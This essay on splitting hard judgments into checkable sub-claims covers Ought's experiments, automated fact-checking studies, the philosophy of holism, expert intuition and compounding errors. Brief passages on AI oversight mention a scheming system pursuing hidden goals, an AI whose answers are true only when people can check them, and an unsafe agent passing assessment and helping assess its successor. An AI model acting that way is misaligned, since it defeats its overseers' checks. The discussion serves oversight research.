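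The setting that worked best at depth 2 used the 1st percentile of the judges' estimates. With only a handful of judges per step, that is practically the lowest estimate, so a single very sceptical judge could cause a tree to be rejected. Most judges were too trusting. Their average estimate was above 50% for most steps, even when the claim was false.

To study the errors, Ought used the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%. It counted nine false positives (false claims that passed) and 12 false negatives (true claims that failed), although its reported precision for that setting implies eight false positives. An error could have several causes. In eight of the nine false positives, judges didn't notice that key evidence was missing, and in eight a step was too complex. Ambiguous or figurative language contributed to three, main claims that weren't clearly false to three, and badly chosen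 rebuttals to two.

One false claim was that a film "features a group of high-school activists". The supporting quotations called the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and described "a movie about slumming brats". A judge who reads only these quotations will reasonably think of teenagers. The reviewer meant immature adults, and one of the activists was a college graduate, but the details that showed this were hard to fit into a short quotation.

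Another claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The sub-claims established that the film was political, that the reviewer emphasized its politics and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread. But the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history, and the sub-claims never showed that the excitement was about its politics. Judges overlooked this gap. The expert writing the rebuttal couldn't point it out, because the rules allowed only quotations and no sentence in the review states what the sub-claims left unproved.

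Of the 12 false negatives, six had evidence too indirect or ambiguous for a small tree, and in five the truth of the main claim was unclear. Mistakes by the experts who built the trees contributed to eight. One instructive case is a paragraph about a film whose heroine, Ruth, puts up with a racist at the nursing home where she works, a truck belching smoke in traffic, and a stranger in a bar who spoils the plot of the novel she is reading. The paragraph as a whole makes the film sound good, but no single sentence says much about the film's quality. The praise comes from the scenes taken together, so an expert limited to short quotations can't show it to a judge.

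Conditions were favourable in some ways. Ought's employees wrote both the claims and the trees, and were told to choose claims that suited depth-2 trees. Many judges also saw several steps of the same tree, though Ought discarded their judgments when they reported that this had influenced them. But better-trained judges and rebuttals in the expert's own words might have prevented several errors. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how isolated judgments go wrong than of how often such errors are unavoidable.

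### Atomic facts

Automated fact-checking supplies much more data. Many systems split a text into atomic facts, short statements that each convey one piece of information, and check each one against a source. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, gave this approach its best-known form. For a text y with a list of atomic facts A and a trusted source C, they defined the score

f(y) = (number of facts in A that C supports) / (number of facts in A).

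Min and colleagues asked three AI systems of the time to write biographies of 183 people. They hired freelancers to correct a machine-made split of the biographies into single facts and check each fact against Wikipedia. Wikipedia supported 42.5% of the facts from InstructGPT, 58.3% from ChatGPT and 71.5% from PerplexityAI, which could search the web. Splitting was useful because about 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts, which a single verdict per sentence would have hidden. The checking was expensive, at $4 per biography, and Min and colleagues built an automatic version that later work took as its starting point.

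The score rests on three assumptions: nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, all facts matter equally, and the source doesn't contradict itself. Biographies checked against Wikipedia come fairly close to meeting these assumptions, but a funding decision would violate all three. Even for biographies, counting all facts equally makes the score depend on how the text is split. A text with one true statement and one false one scores 50%, but if someone divides the true statement into three, the same text scores 75%. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) confirms that the splitting method changes such scores in practice.

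Splitting can also separate a fact from the words that make it correct. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." One existing program splits this into several pieces, including "France has population of 64.5 million". A checker whose figures include the overseas departments will reject that piece, although the original sentence is correct.

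Researchers have tried several ways to put the missing words back. Some programs replace pronouns with names, or add enough detail to distinguish two people with the same name. VeriScore keeps the year and the exclusion in one longer sentence, but a wrong year makes the entire sentence count as false. Liu and colleagues' program instead attaches the year and the exclusion to the basic fact as separate qualifiers and marks each one right or wrong. When both programs used the same large model on 157 biographies, its scores differed from human scores by 0.082 on average, compared with 0.090 for VeriScore.

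These repairs don't fix every claim. Liu and colleagues' program extracted 10,032 claims from 200 longer answers on subjects such as psychology and virology, or about 50 per answer. An AI judge rated 95.4% of the claims as understandable without the rest of the text, which leaves an average of about two per answer that weren't. VeriScore did better, with 98.0%, but it sometimes added context that the original text didn't contain.

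A more basic limit is that rewording a claim only restores what a checker needs to understand it. Ought's judges understood the claim that activists were at high school. They lacked facts from other parts of the review that were relevant to whether it was true, and no rewording of the claim could have supplied those facts.

### When splitting makes checking more accurate

Unlike Ought's experiment, fact-checking studies can compare the same checker's work on whole claims and on claims split into pieces. The paper *MiniCheck* (2024) reports that GPT-4's accuracy barely changed when it judged claims piece by piece, which took two to four times as much time and money.

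Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, looked for the conditions under which splitting a text into pieces helps or hurts checking. Their system searched for evidence on each piece separately, had a checking model score the piece, and combined the scores into a verdict on the whole text. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of a checker's accuracy on supported texts and its accuracy on unsupported texts. Guessing scores 50%.

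| Texts | Checking model | Whole text | Split by VeriScore | Split by FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims from Wikipedia | AlignScore | 54.8% | 52.2% | 56.9% |
| Claims from Wikipedia | MiniCheck | 80.0% | 74.7% | 71.1% |
| ChatGPT answers | MiniCheck | 56.8% | 59.0% | 56.3% |
| ChatGPT answers | GPT-4o-mini | 65.3% | 67.3% | 57.9% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that splitting tends to help weaker checkers and harm stronger ones. Splitting makes each judgment simpler, but this helps less when the checker could already judge the whole, and each extra piece adds another chance of a faulty split or an irrelevant search result. FActScore's method, which produced the most pieces, harmed the stronger checkers most. There were exceptions, such as GPT-4o-mini, a stronger checker that did slightly better with VeriScore's split.

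Hu and colleagues examined texts that the checker judged correctly whole but wrongly in pieces. Some splits dropped a detail or a logical link, such as a cause or a contrast. Others produced vague pieces. From a passage about what would determine the success of the Su-57, a Russian fighter aircraft, one method extracted "Another factor is its ability to meet the needs of the Russian military", which leaves out what it is a factor in. Much of this can be fixed. When GPT-4o looked for such errors and revised the split, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on the ChatGPT answers split by FActScore's method rose from 57.9% to 67.0%, slightly above its accuracy on whole texts.

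*TriQua* tested checkers that were given the evidence along with the claim. Judging the claim whole gave the best results overall. On F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, the larger of two models scored 86.2 when it judged claims whole and 85.9 when it used Liu and colleagues' method of splitting them. The smaller model scored 87.6 on whole claims and 83.5 on split ones. Liu and colleagues point out that this test favours whole judgments because nobody has to search for evidence, and a narrow piece may make a better search query than a long claim. Splitting did worse mainly because it led to true claims being rejected, since a claim was rejected if any one of its pieces was. *DecMetrics* (2025) reports a slight loss from splitting under the same rule, which Ought also used, and attributes it to inessential pieces that are hard to verify.

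*CREDENCE* (2026), by contrast, reports that splitting claims improved the verdicts of a small checking model with 8 billion parameters. In one biomedical claim, the verdict depended on a statement about the degeneration of certain neurons, and the model got it right once it judged that statement alone. The paper's splits also beat FActScore's on all five data sets, by 1.3 to 21.9 percentage points. But the paper describes its rule for combining the pieces in two incompatible ways, as a majority vote and as a rule under which one refuted piece decides the verdict, so it's hard to know what produced the gains.

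All these checkers are programs, and we can only guess how far the pattern applies to people. If it does apply, that is mildly encouraging, because supervisors want to split exactly the questions that people are bad at checking whole. But Hu and colleagues' clearest example of a weak checker that benefited improved only from 54.8% to 56.9%, so it remained nearly useless.

### Misleading texts made of true facts

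Checking every fact correctly may not settle whether a text is honest. *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (2021) lists cherry-picking, which means selecting evidence to suggest a misleading trend, and true information presented misleadingly. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes the difficulty in terms of what readers infer, since splitting a text can preserve its truth but lose what it implies. *SoK* found no criterion in the work it covers that would guarantee that a split preserves even the truth.

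Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, built a test of this called MontageLie. They took 1,303 summaries of television episodes and books and had GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, list the events in each. They then shuffled each list and had the model write a smooth new story in the shuffled order. In their illustration, Mike is violent towards Amy, she leaves him, and she later goes out with John. The rearranged version puts the outing first, so Amy seems to have provoked the violence. Two people inspected 200 of the altered stories and found that at least 98% at every level of difficulty kept the original events intact.

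Zheng and colleagues measured how often a method gave a correct summary a higher score than an altered one, where chance is 50%. FActScore did so 50.5% of the time, about what guessing would achieve. GPT-4o-mini reached 64.2% when it read the whole text. Their own method checks each event and then compares the order of events in the source with the order in the summary. It reached 65.3%, well above FActScore but only 1.1 points above having the same model read the whole text.

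The altered stories give the events in a false order, and the standard split discards that order. Someone could add the order as further sub-claims. Twelve events form 66 pairs, but 11 checks are enough, because the entire order is correct if each event comes after the one listed before it. Missing relations of this kind are a fault in the list of sub-claims, like the missing question about deception in Xu and colleagues' transcripts.

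Omissions are harder to repair. Min and colleagues show an AI-written biography of Mary I of England that ends with her exclusion from the succession and the humiliation of being declared illegitimate. Its facts are correct, but it never explains how she regained her place and became queen. Similarly, a company might truthfully report that no patient in a drug trial had serious side effects in the first week, when the trial lasted six months. To catch this, a list of sub-claims needs one like "the report omits nothing that would change a reader's conclusion", which only someone who knows the whole trial can judge. A debater who makes only true points can mislead a judge in the same way, by choosing which ones to include.

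### Why relevant context can lie anywhere

Philosophers of science met this problem long before anyone tried to automate fact-checking. Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and philosopher, argued in 1906 that an experiment never tests a hypothesis alone. A hypothesis H predicts an observation O only together with assumptions A₁, …, Aₙ about the instruments, the conditions and other theories. If O fails to appear, logic allows only this inference:

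from (H ∧ A₁ ∧ … ∧ Aₙ) → O and ¬O, conclude ¬H ∨ ¬A₁ ∨ … ∨ ¬Aₙ.

At least one of them is false, but the experiment doesn't determine which. The safety team choosing between two programmes has the same problem when B's main result fails to appear in a second model. B's method may not work, the team may have made a programming error, or the second model may have been too small to show the effect.

In the nineteenth century, astronomers noticed that Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's theory predicted. They kept the theory, supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and in 1846 found Neptune. Mercury also strayed from its predicted path, so they looked for another planet, which they called Vulcan. Vulcan did not exist, and in 1915 Einstein explained Mercury's orbit with a new theory of gravity. A checker shown only one planet's measurements and asked whether Newton was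 wrong would have had no good reason to answer differently in the two cases.

The American philosopher W. V. Quine extended Duhem's argument in 1951 from physics to all our beliefs. In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* he held that experience tests our statements about the world "only as a corporate body". This view, known as confirmation holism, implies that a person can keep any belief, whatever the evidence, by changing enough of the others. Taken strictly, it would rule out separate checks. Quine later settled for a weaker version, in which clusters of statements have testable content of their own. A judgment could then be split as long as each cluster stays whole, much as Simon and Alexander recommended for parts that interact strongly.

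In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), Jerry Fodor called the confirmation of beliefs isotropic, meaning that anything a person knows may turn out to be relevant to any hypothesis. Botany could bear on astronomy, he wrote, if someone thought of a way to connect them. Researchers do this when they use traces of radioactive carbon in tree rings to work out how active the Sun was thousands of years ago. Perception, by contrast, draws on a restricted stock of information, according to Fodor. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even to someone who has just measured them. A judge who has only two quotations about "kids" and "brats" is similarly cut off from the knowledge that would correct her.

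Fodor added that whether a belief is reasonable depends partly on properties of the entire system of beliefs, such as the simplicity of the theory the belief belongs to. The paragraph about Ruth is a small example, since its praise comes from the paragraph as a whole and isn't in any single sentence.

The philosophical argument implies that when a judgment is split, no rule can fix in advance which context a checker needs. Only someone who understands both tree rings and the Sun would know that tree rings belong in a file about the Sun. But the argument doesn't imply that isolated checks will fail often. Although anything might be relevant to a judgment, usually very little is, and doctors and juries decide reasonably well while ignoring almost everything they know.

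### Giving the checker more context

In some of Ought's cases, showing the checker a quotation of 300 characters instead of 200 would have been enough. In others, the relevant details were scattered through a review of around 5,000 characters, and the only safe choice would have been to show the checker the whole review.

Suppose a split has n pieces, each with its own evidence of length e, and every checker also receives context of length c. Together the checkers read n(e + c), while one person judging the original question reads the full text, of length T. In Ought's depth-2 trees, n was 4.2 on average and e was about 400 characters. If T is 5,000 characters, the split saves reading only when c is below about 790 characters. If every checker received the full text, they would read about 21,000 characters in total, over four times as much as one person judging the original question.

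Supervisors might accept that cost for questions too big for any one person, but then another limit applies. If a person can take in at most k, splitting makes an impossible judgment possible only when

e + c ≤ k < T.

Once the necessary context approaches T, the checker has to take in everything the original judgment required, though she still answers a narrower question. A reviewer who reads a full proposal only to decide whether the budget is realistic may well judge the budget better than one who also has to rate the science. That is a good reason to split judgments that one person could manage whole, but it doesn't help with judgments too big for one person.

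A smaller amount of well-chosen context would avoid this. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of context matters. They split 399 rumours from Twitter into 1,169 sub-claims. Three doctoral students read news articles about each rumour, labelled every sub-claim true, false or unverified, and marked the sentences that justified the label. Qwen3-14B, an AI model, then judged the rumours that were true or false. Its F1 score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.564 when it received each rumour whole with all the evidence. The score rose to 0.627 when the model received the sub-claims, each with its correct label and the sentences chosen for it. When all the evidence followed each sub-claim instead of the chosen sentences, the score was 0.587, a gain that could be due to chance. On two other data sets,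 repeating all the evidence after each sub-claim, without any labels, lowered the score from 0.755 to 0.688 and from 0.737 to 0.725, though the smaller drop could be due to chance.

The single model saw all the sub-claims together, so this is evidence that repeated material clutters a judgment. It doesn't show how separate people would do with more context. The successful condition also had help that a real supervisor would lack. It included the correct labels, which the checkers are supposed to supply. Without them, the well-chosen sentences gave a score of only 0.549, below the result with no split. The students could also choose the right sentences only because they had read the articles.

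If nobody can read everything, an AI system could choose the context, but that again makes the checker depend on the system under review. The checker could also ask for more context or answer that she can't tell. Akhter and colleagues argue that declining to answer does less harm than guessing wrong, but their figures give this little support. A program that answered "unverified" 35% of the time led to a final score of 0.58, compared with 0.60 for one that did so 16% of the time. The checker also has to suspect that something is missing before she does either, and nothing about the phrase "rich kids angry at their parents" suggests that the rest of the review would change its meaning.

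Ought proposed an easier fix that it hadn't yet tried. The person writing the rebuttal would be allowed to make claims in her own words and support them with quotations. Someone who has read the whole review could then condense scattered context into a new leaf, such as "one of the activists has graduated from college", which another judge can check against one line of text. The fix would also have helped with the Chinese film, since the rebuttal could have stated that none of the sub-claims showed what the reviewer was glad about.

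The repair depends on a rebutter who, like the opponent in debate, knows the whole text and wants to find the flaw. It also works only when the missing context fits into a statement that someone can check on its own. To check "this paragraph makes the film sound good", a judge only has to read the paragraph about Ruth, which is about 130 words long. But the impression that a government is preparing for war might rest on 1,000 pages of reports, none of which is alarming alone. A rebutter can state that impression in one sentence, but a judge would have to read the reports to check it.

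## Sub-claims that still need expert judgment

A checker can have all the context she needs and still be unable to judge a sub-claim. Someone with no medical training could read a patient's entire file, study the X-ray for an hour and miss the fracture. People can sometimes split a hard sub-claim into pieces that anyone could check, but for some questions the smaller pieces still seem to require an expert's judgment.

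### What is left after the crisp parts

Bowkis and colleagues expect some sub-claims to still need expert judgment when researchers estimate whether a new AI system is scheming, meaning that it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. Researchers can't safely give the system a chance to do serious harm and watch what it does, so they rely on indirect evidence. This includes experiments on model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to have some flaw. They then have to decide how relevant each experiment is to the new system. Getting this wrong for one experiment could invalidate every safety assessment that cites it.

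Someone could try to split that question again. Suppose the researchers in E trained M to hide a goal and then found the goal by examining M's internal computations. A checker can confirm from the records that the method worked in 18 of 20 attempts. But E's relevance also depends on whether a goal that arose by accident would leave the same traces as one that researchers trained in deliberately, and on whether the new system is similar enough to M. Experts who disagree about E's relevance will probably disagree about these two questions too. The split helps because it separates out the part that a checker can confirm and shows where the experts disagree, but the other two questions still need expert judgment.

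Some sub-claims look clear-cut but still require judgment. Suppose one AI system searches another for bad behaviour and reports no cases of deception. A checker can easily confirm that the report lists none, but how much that means depends on which behaviours the first system chose to look for, how it built the test situations, and how it interpreted and presented the results.

Amplification and debate both assume that one person can give a clear and correct verdict on each piece. Bowkis and colleagues ask only that each piece be easier to judge than the whole. Nobody knows how often alignment research meets this standard, so they suggest testing non-experts on tasks that specialists can judge easily, or on finished research projects whose results people already know. Researchers could then check verdicts on the whole question and on its pieces against the right answer. But nobody yet knows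 the right answer about E, so the results would have to carry over from questions that experts can settle to one they can't.

### Knowing by steps and knowing from examples

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano offer an explanation of why some leaves are hard to split. They had people debate physics problems in front of human judges, and worked from the hypothesis that there are broadly two ways to know something. One is to reason step by step, as in a proof or a calculation. The other is to learn from data and generalize, as a doctor does when she recognizes measles after seeing hundreds of rashes. A proof splits well because each step can become a leaf, but the doctor may have no steps to offer because her confidence comes from all the rashes she has seen.

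Barnes and Christiano claim that experts are justified in being 90% confident in an answer far more often than they can write, in a reasonable time, an argument that establishes it with that confidence and that a layperson could verify at every step. Experts keep their arguments short by using concepts that a layperson lacks. An expert may trust these concepts because of long experience rather than because she can derive them from simpler principles.

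Barnes and Christiano give no figures for this claim, but their physics debates show how long such arguments can get. Two honest arguments had each reached about 30 steps with less than half written out. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on a leaf, which they thought was probably too much to ask. A reply under their post describes an expert who distrusts an argument because, after many physics problems, that approach feels messy to her. She may be right, but a judge can't check her intuition. That limitation matters most when an opponent builds a long false argument whose flaw neither side can locate.

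The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called such knowledge tacit. "We can know more than we can tell," he wrote in *The Tacit Dimension*, and gave the example of recognizing a face without being able to say how. According to *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge*, he thought that scientists rely on it too, and that the hunches and informed guesses involved in exploration need not be expressible as propositions. But as *Tacit knowledge* (2020) points out, Polanyi admitted that it isn't easy to say exactly what his slogan means. It matters for splitting judgments whether the knowledge can't be put into words or just hasn't been yet.

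Experts can sometimes put at least part of an intuitive judgment into words. Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), describe nurses who could tell that a premature or sick newborn was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't explain how they knew. Researchers asked them about particular incidents and compiled a list of cues from their answers. Some of the cues were new to the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. Nurses at another hospital confirmed the findings, and the researchers used the list to create a training course.

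Each of those cues could serve as a leaf. But a layperson with the list might not do as well as the nurses, because she might not recognize a cue when she saw it. The researchers also had good reason to break the nurses' intuition down into cues, because blood tests had shown it to be right.

### Ramanujan and the tree of small steps

Mathematics should be the best case for small steps, because mathematicians can break proofs into steps that others can check. In a 2019 post, *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*, Alex Zhu questioned whether such steps are enough even in mathematics. HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH", is an idealized version of amplification, a tree of copies of one person in which each copy can consult those below it. One reasoner epistemically dominates another if, roughly, it knows everything the other knows. Zhu asked whether HCH could epistemically dominate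 an AI system that proved theorems the way Srinivasa Ramanujan did.

Ramanujan, an Indian mathematician, was famous for sudden insights. A friend once gave him a puzzle about a street with houses numbered 1 to n, where n is between 50 and 500. The house numbers to the left of house x have the same sum as those to its right, and the task is to find n and x. Ramanujan replied with a continued fraction (a fraction whose denominator contains another fraction, and so on) that solved the puzzle for streets of every length. He said he knew as soon as he heard the problem that the answer was a continued fraction, asked himself which one, and then the answer came to mind.

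The steps are short once someone has found them. Setting the two sums equal gives

x(x − 1)/2 = n(n + 1)/2 − x(x + 1)/2,

which simplifies to 2x² = n(n + 1), and then to

(2n + 1)² − 2(2x)² = 1.

This has the form m² − 2y² = 1, a case of Pell's equation. Its solutions come from the continued fraction for √2, which is 1 + 1/(2 + 1/(2 + …)). Cutting the fraction off at the right places gives m/y = 3/2, 17/12, 99/70, 577/408 and so on. The fourth gives n = 288 and x = 204, the only solution in the required range. Anyone with a calculator can confirm that the numbers from 1 to 203 and those from 205 to 288 each add up to 20,706.

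Zhu accepts that explicit steps are enough to verify Ramanujan's results, but doubts that such steps could reproduce the intuition Ramanujan used to find them. This matters for supervision because an AI system with similar intuition might also rely on it where nobody has a proof to check.

One reply is that the story exaggerates the mystery. An experienced mathematician could spot Pell's equation in about a minute, and the link from there to continued fractions is standard. Bruce Berndt, who proved all 3,542 theorems in the notebooks from before Ramanujan moved to Cambridge, was convinced that Ramanujan had worked everything out. Ramanujan's well-known remark about 1729, that it is the smallest number expressible as the sum of two cubes in two ways, was already in a notebook.

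The reply explains Ramanujan's speed by the hundreds or thousands of hours he had spent on one area of mathematics. This makes him less strange, but it doesn't make his knowledge easier to split, because a lay checker hasn't spent those hours. The reply concludes that anyone who can imitate today's best mathematicians should be able to imitate Ramanujan. That works if the people in the tree already have expert intuition, but splitting was meant to work with people who don't.

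Another reply suggests that the tree would have to work out how the AI system finds its theorems and then reason the same way deliberately. Christiano had assumed that dominating a computation of size N would take the tree at most kN work, for some modest constant k. According to the reply, that estimate may be too low, because understanding an opaque method might require new theory as well as a lot of work. If the work grew with the square of N, a computation a thousand times larger would take a million times as much work to understand. The discussion didn't settle how fast the work would grow.

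The people checking sub-claims might not need to understand an AI system's intuition to rely on it. People rely on a good doctor's ability to recognize measles on sight because she is usually right, and checkers could rely on an AI system's intuition for the same reason.

### When an intuition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing how intuitive judgments go wrong, while Gary Klein studied professionals whose intuitions worked well, such as fire commanders. They expected to disagree when they wrote their paper, but they mostly agreed. Both accepted Herbert Simon's view that skilled intuition is recognition. A cue in the situation brings stored information to mind, which supplies the answer. The commanders Klein studied usually considered only one plan. They recognized that it fit the fire, then tested it in their imagination.

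Kahneman and Klein conclude that an intuition deserves trust only if the environment is regular enough to contain valid cues and the person has had a chance to learn them through long practice with rapid, unambiguous feedback. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, add that experience gives accurate feedback only when the task is predictable.

An expert's confidence is a poor substitute for this test. According to Kahneman and Klein, people often feel confident because their information is consistent, even when it is flimsy. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell how well each would do. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he still felt just as sure about each new candidate. Barnes and Christiano may be right that experts often have good grounds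 for 90% confidence, but an expert's report that she feels 90% sure doesn't establish that she has such grounds.

Her profession doesn't settle it either. Kahneman and Klein cite a 1992 review by James Shanteau that found real expertise among physicists, mathematicians and livestock judges, and poor performance among stockbrokers and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. Kahneman and Klein think such mixed skill is the rule, so a supervisor has to apply their test to each leaf separately. The table applies it to five questions. The answers for the three research questions are inferred from the test and are not Kahneman and Klein's own findings.

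| Question | Are there reliable cues? | When does the judge learn the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Is this newborn developing an infection? | Yes | Soon, from blood tests |
| Will this experiment's code run without errors? | Yes | Within hours |
| Will this pilot project lead to a useful result? | Some | After a year or more, and only if someone funds it |
| Is experiment E relevant to a future AI system? | Unknown | Perhaps never |
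| Which government will be in power there in 15 years? | Hardly any | After 15 years |

Strategic judgments often resemble the last row. Kahneman and Klein cite Philip Tetlock's long study of political forecasts, in which highly educated specialists did no better at long-range prediction than untrained newspaper readers. They blame the environment rather than the specialists, because large historical events depend on accidents that nobody could foresee. Yet they also count warfare, like poker, as an environment where the outcome is uncertain but good moves reliably improve the odds. A single strategic assessment can therefore contain some sub-claims that experts judge well and others that they judge badly. For example, an officer who has watched dozens of military exercises may be good at telling whether the latest troop movements look like another one, but bad at predicting whether the government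 will want a war in ten years.

Feedback on research judgments can also be missing or misleading. A funder rarely finds out what the rejected projects would have achieved, and the money itself helps the chosen ones succeed, so she can seem to have chosen well when her funding made the difference. Kahneman and Klein give a medical example of misleading feedback. A doctor in the early twentieth century often sensed that patients were about to develop typhoid, and checked by feeling their tongues. He didn't wash his hands between patients, so he was giving them the disease he predicted.

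Science can recover from bad intuitions if experiments eventually expose them. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether. Physicists in the nineteenth century widely believed that this medium carried light, until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 forced them to give it up. Bowkis and colleagues fear that alignment researchers could discover that a verdict was over-optimistic by releasing a dangerous system. So by Kahneman and Klein's test, nobody has yet had the chance to develop a trustworthy intuition about how relevant E is.

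### Checking the record instead of the reasoning

When the test is met, a checker can replace a sub-claim that needs expert judgment with one she can check about the expert's track record. For example, if she can't tell whether a newborn looks ill, she can count how often the nurse has been right before. Mathematicians have found nearly all of Ramanujan's nearly 3,900 results correct, which would have been a good reason to believe one he hadn't proved.

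A track record has to be fairly long to be useful. An adviser who is right 70% of the time has about a 3.5% chance of getting at least 18 of 20 independent questions right, and so looking like a 90% adviser. If a foundation tests ten such advisers and hires the one with the best score, the chance that she scored at least 18 is about 30%. A large hospital can easily collect 20 infections, but a foundation that makes one major decision a year would need 20 years to collect as many decisions.

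The old questions must also resemble the new one, and this is especially hard to establish for an AI system. A perfect record on questions that people can check fits two hypotheses equally well: that the system's answers are true, and that they are true only when people can check them. Further success on checkable questions can't distinguish between the two, so someone has to judge on other grounds how likely the second is. Training on human approval is a reason to take that second hypothesis seriously.

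Bowkis and colleagues raise a similar difficulty about training. Developers could train a system to predict the results of existing honesty tests, which is easy to score, and hope that it also becomes good at designing new ones. But they can't directly measure whether the skill carried over if nobody can judge the new tests.

### Splitting the learning itself

Christiano's proposal, learning the prior, is to let people supervise the step from data to conclusion. A prior is a judgment of how plausible an idea is before looking at the data. Beth Barnes explains a simplified version in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* with an example about dog breeds. Every husky in a set of labelled photos is standing on snow, but some huskies in the new photos people want to label are on grass. An ordinary image classifier might learn to identify huskies by the many white pixels at the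 bottom of a photo, and fail on the new photos.

In Barnes's version, a program searches instead for a written set of instructions, z, on how to recognize each breed. People answer two kinds of small question. How plausible is z in itself? And if z is correct, how likely is it that photo x has label y? Models learn to imitate their answers, so that nobody has to go through every photo. The program then looks for the z that maximizes

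log P(z) + Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z),

where the sum runs over the labelled photos. Finally, people use the winning instructions to label the new photos, and a model learns to imitate those labels.

Suppose people find "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" 100 times as plausible as "a husky is any picture with a white lower half". If both instructions fit the labelled photos equally well, the first remains 100 times as plausible. Strong evidence can still overrule this prior. If five photos each have a label that is three times as likely under the second instruction, together they favour it by a factor of 3⁵ = 243, which is enough to outweigh the initial factor of 100.

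This answers Barnes and Christiano's problem because it splits the kind of knowledge that seemed to have no steps. Nobody needs to have looked at thousands of dogs. But one of the leaves, the plausibility of z, still requires judgment. Almost anyone can judge whether z is plausible when it describes dogs, but only a specialist could judge instructions for predicting how a protein folds.

The proposal also requires a form of z that people can use. Barnes thinks the biggest problem is that language may be unable to convey some knowledge efficiently. A text containing everything an image classifier has learned would be extremely long. She suggests that z could instead be a neural network with notes on what its parts detect. A blind person could then identify a husky from parts labelled "pointy ears" and "fluffy coat" without working through the pixels. The notes might be wrong, since a snow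 detector labelled "husky" would fit the original photos perfectly. People might catch the mistake by noticing that the detector responds to pictures without ears or a tail. Searching so many possible texts or networks is also hard, and Barnes calls the idea "more of a research proposal than an algorithm". *Notes on learning the prior* also treats the form of z as the central issue.

Learning the prior can spare a person the years of practice that Kahneman and Klein require. Even with a perfect z, though, it needs a regular environment and many past cases with known answers, just as a track record does. Photos of dogs meet both requirements, but past research programmes are few, and experts often disagree about which ones succeeded.

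A foundation could start collecting better data now by asking reviewers for probabilities on dated predictions, such as whether a monitor will catch 80% of planted violations in next year's test. After a few years it would know whose judgment to trust on such questions. It would still have no record of how well reviewers judge whether reaching one programme's goal is worth three times as much as reaching another's, because no test next year will settle that.

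## Combining the answers: errors that build up, share a cause or contradict each other

Even when a competent expert has judged every sub-claim, someone has to combine the verdicts, and strategic assessments show that this step can fail badly. In October 2002, US intelligence agencies jointly concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The United States invaded the next spring. By July 2004 nobody had found any such weapons, according to PBS's *Panel Criticizes CIA for Incorrect Iraq Intelligence* (2004).

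The US Senate Intelligence Committee published a 511-page report on the estimate that month. Its main finding was that analysts had overstated most of the major judgments or lacked the intelligence to support them, so many of the pieces would have failed a careful check. But the Committee also described mistakes analysts made in putting the pieces together, which nobody could have caught by checking each piece separately.

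### Judgments built on other judgments

Analysts wrote that Iraq had started producing chemical weapons again and had stockpiled as much as 500 tonnes of chemical agent, much of it in the past year. They relied largely on an earlier judgment that Iraq may have been moving chemical weapons around in the spring of 2002. That judgment was itself based largely on a still earlier one, that a particular tanker truck was a possible sign of chemical or biological weapons activity.

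The Committee called this layering. It criticized the analysts for not carrying forward their doubts about the truck, so a reader of the estimate couldn't tell how little direct evidence there was. It didn't object to building one judgment on another, which analysts often have to do. The members unanimously supported the conclusion about layering, according to a summary by the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group.

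Suppose each of the three steps was 70% likely if the one before it was true. (The Committee gave no such figures.) A checker who takes the movement of weapons as given and judges only the last step will correctly report 70%. But the chance that all three steps hold is 0.7³, or about 34%. The probability that Iraq was making chemical weapons could be higher, because it could have been making them even if the truck had nothing to do with them.

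More generally, if a conclusion needs n steps and each is right with independent probability r, they are all right with probability rⁿ.

| Chance that each step is right | 5 steps | 10 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 98% | 90% | 82% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.8% | 99% | 98% | 90% |

If a checker is right 98% of the time and the errors are independent, checking an argument with 50 steps will probably produce at least one mistake. The result could be very different if the errors aren't independent. For ten steps, the chance that every check is right is 80% if no two errors ever occur together and 98% if they always do.

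Bowkis and colleagues describe a plan for AI safety that could produce the same layering. Researchers and today's AI agents would assess whether the next generation of agents is safe, then those agents would help assess the generation after them, and so on. If each assessment has a 98% chance of being right, the chance that ten in a row are all right is 82%. The real figure could be lower, because an unsafe agent that passed its assessment would help assess its successor.

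### More checkers for each piece

The obvious remedy is to have several people check each step and take a vote. If three checkers are each right with independent probability r, the majority is right with probability

r³ + 3r²(1 − r).

For r = 0.98 this is about 0.9988, and the chance of getting all 50 steps right rises from 36% to 94%. That improvement is worth increasing the number of checks from 50 to 150.

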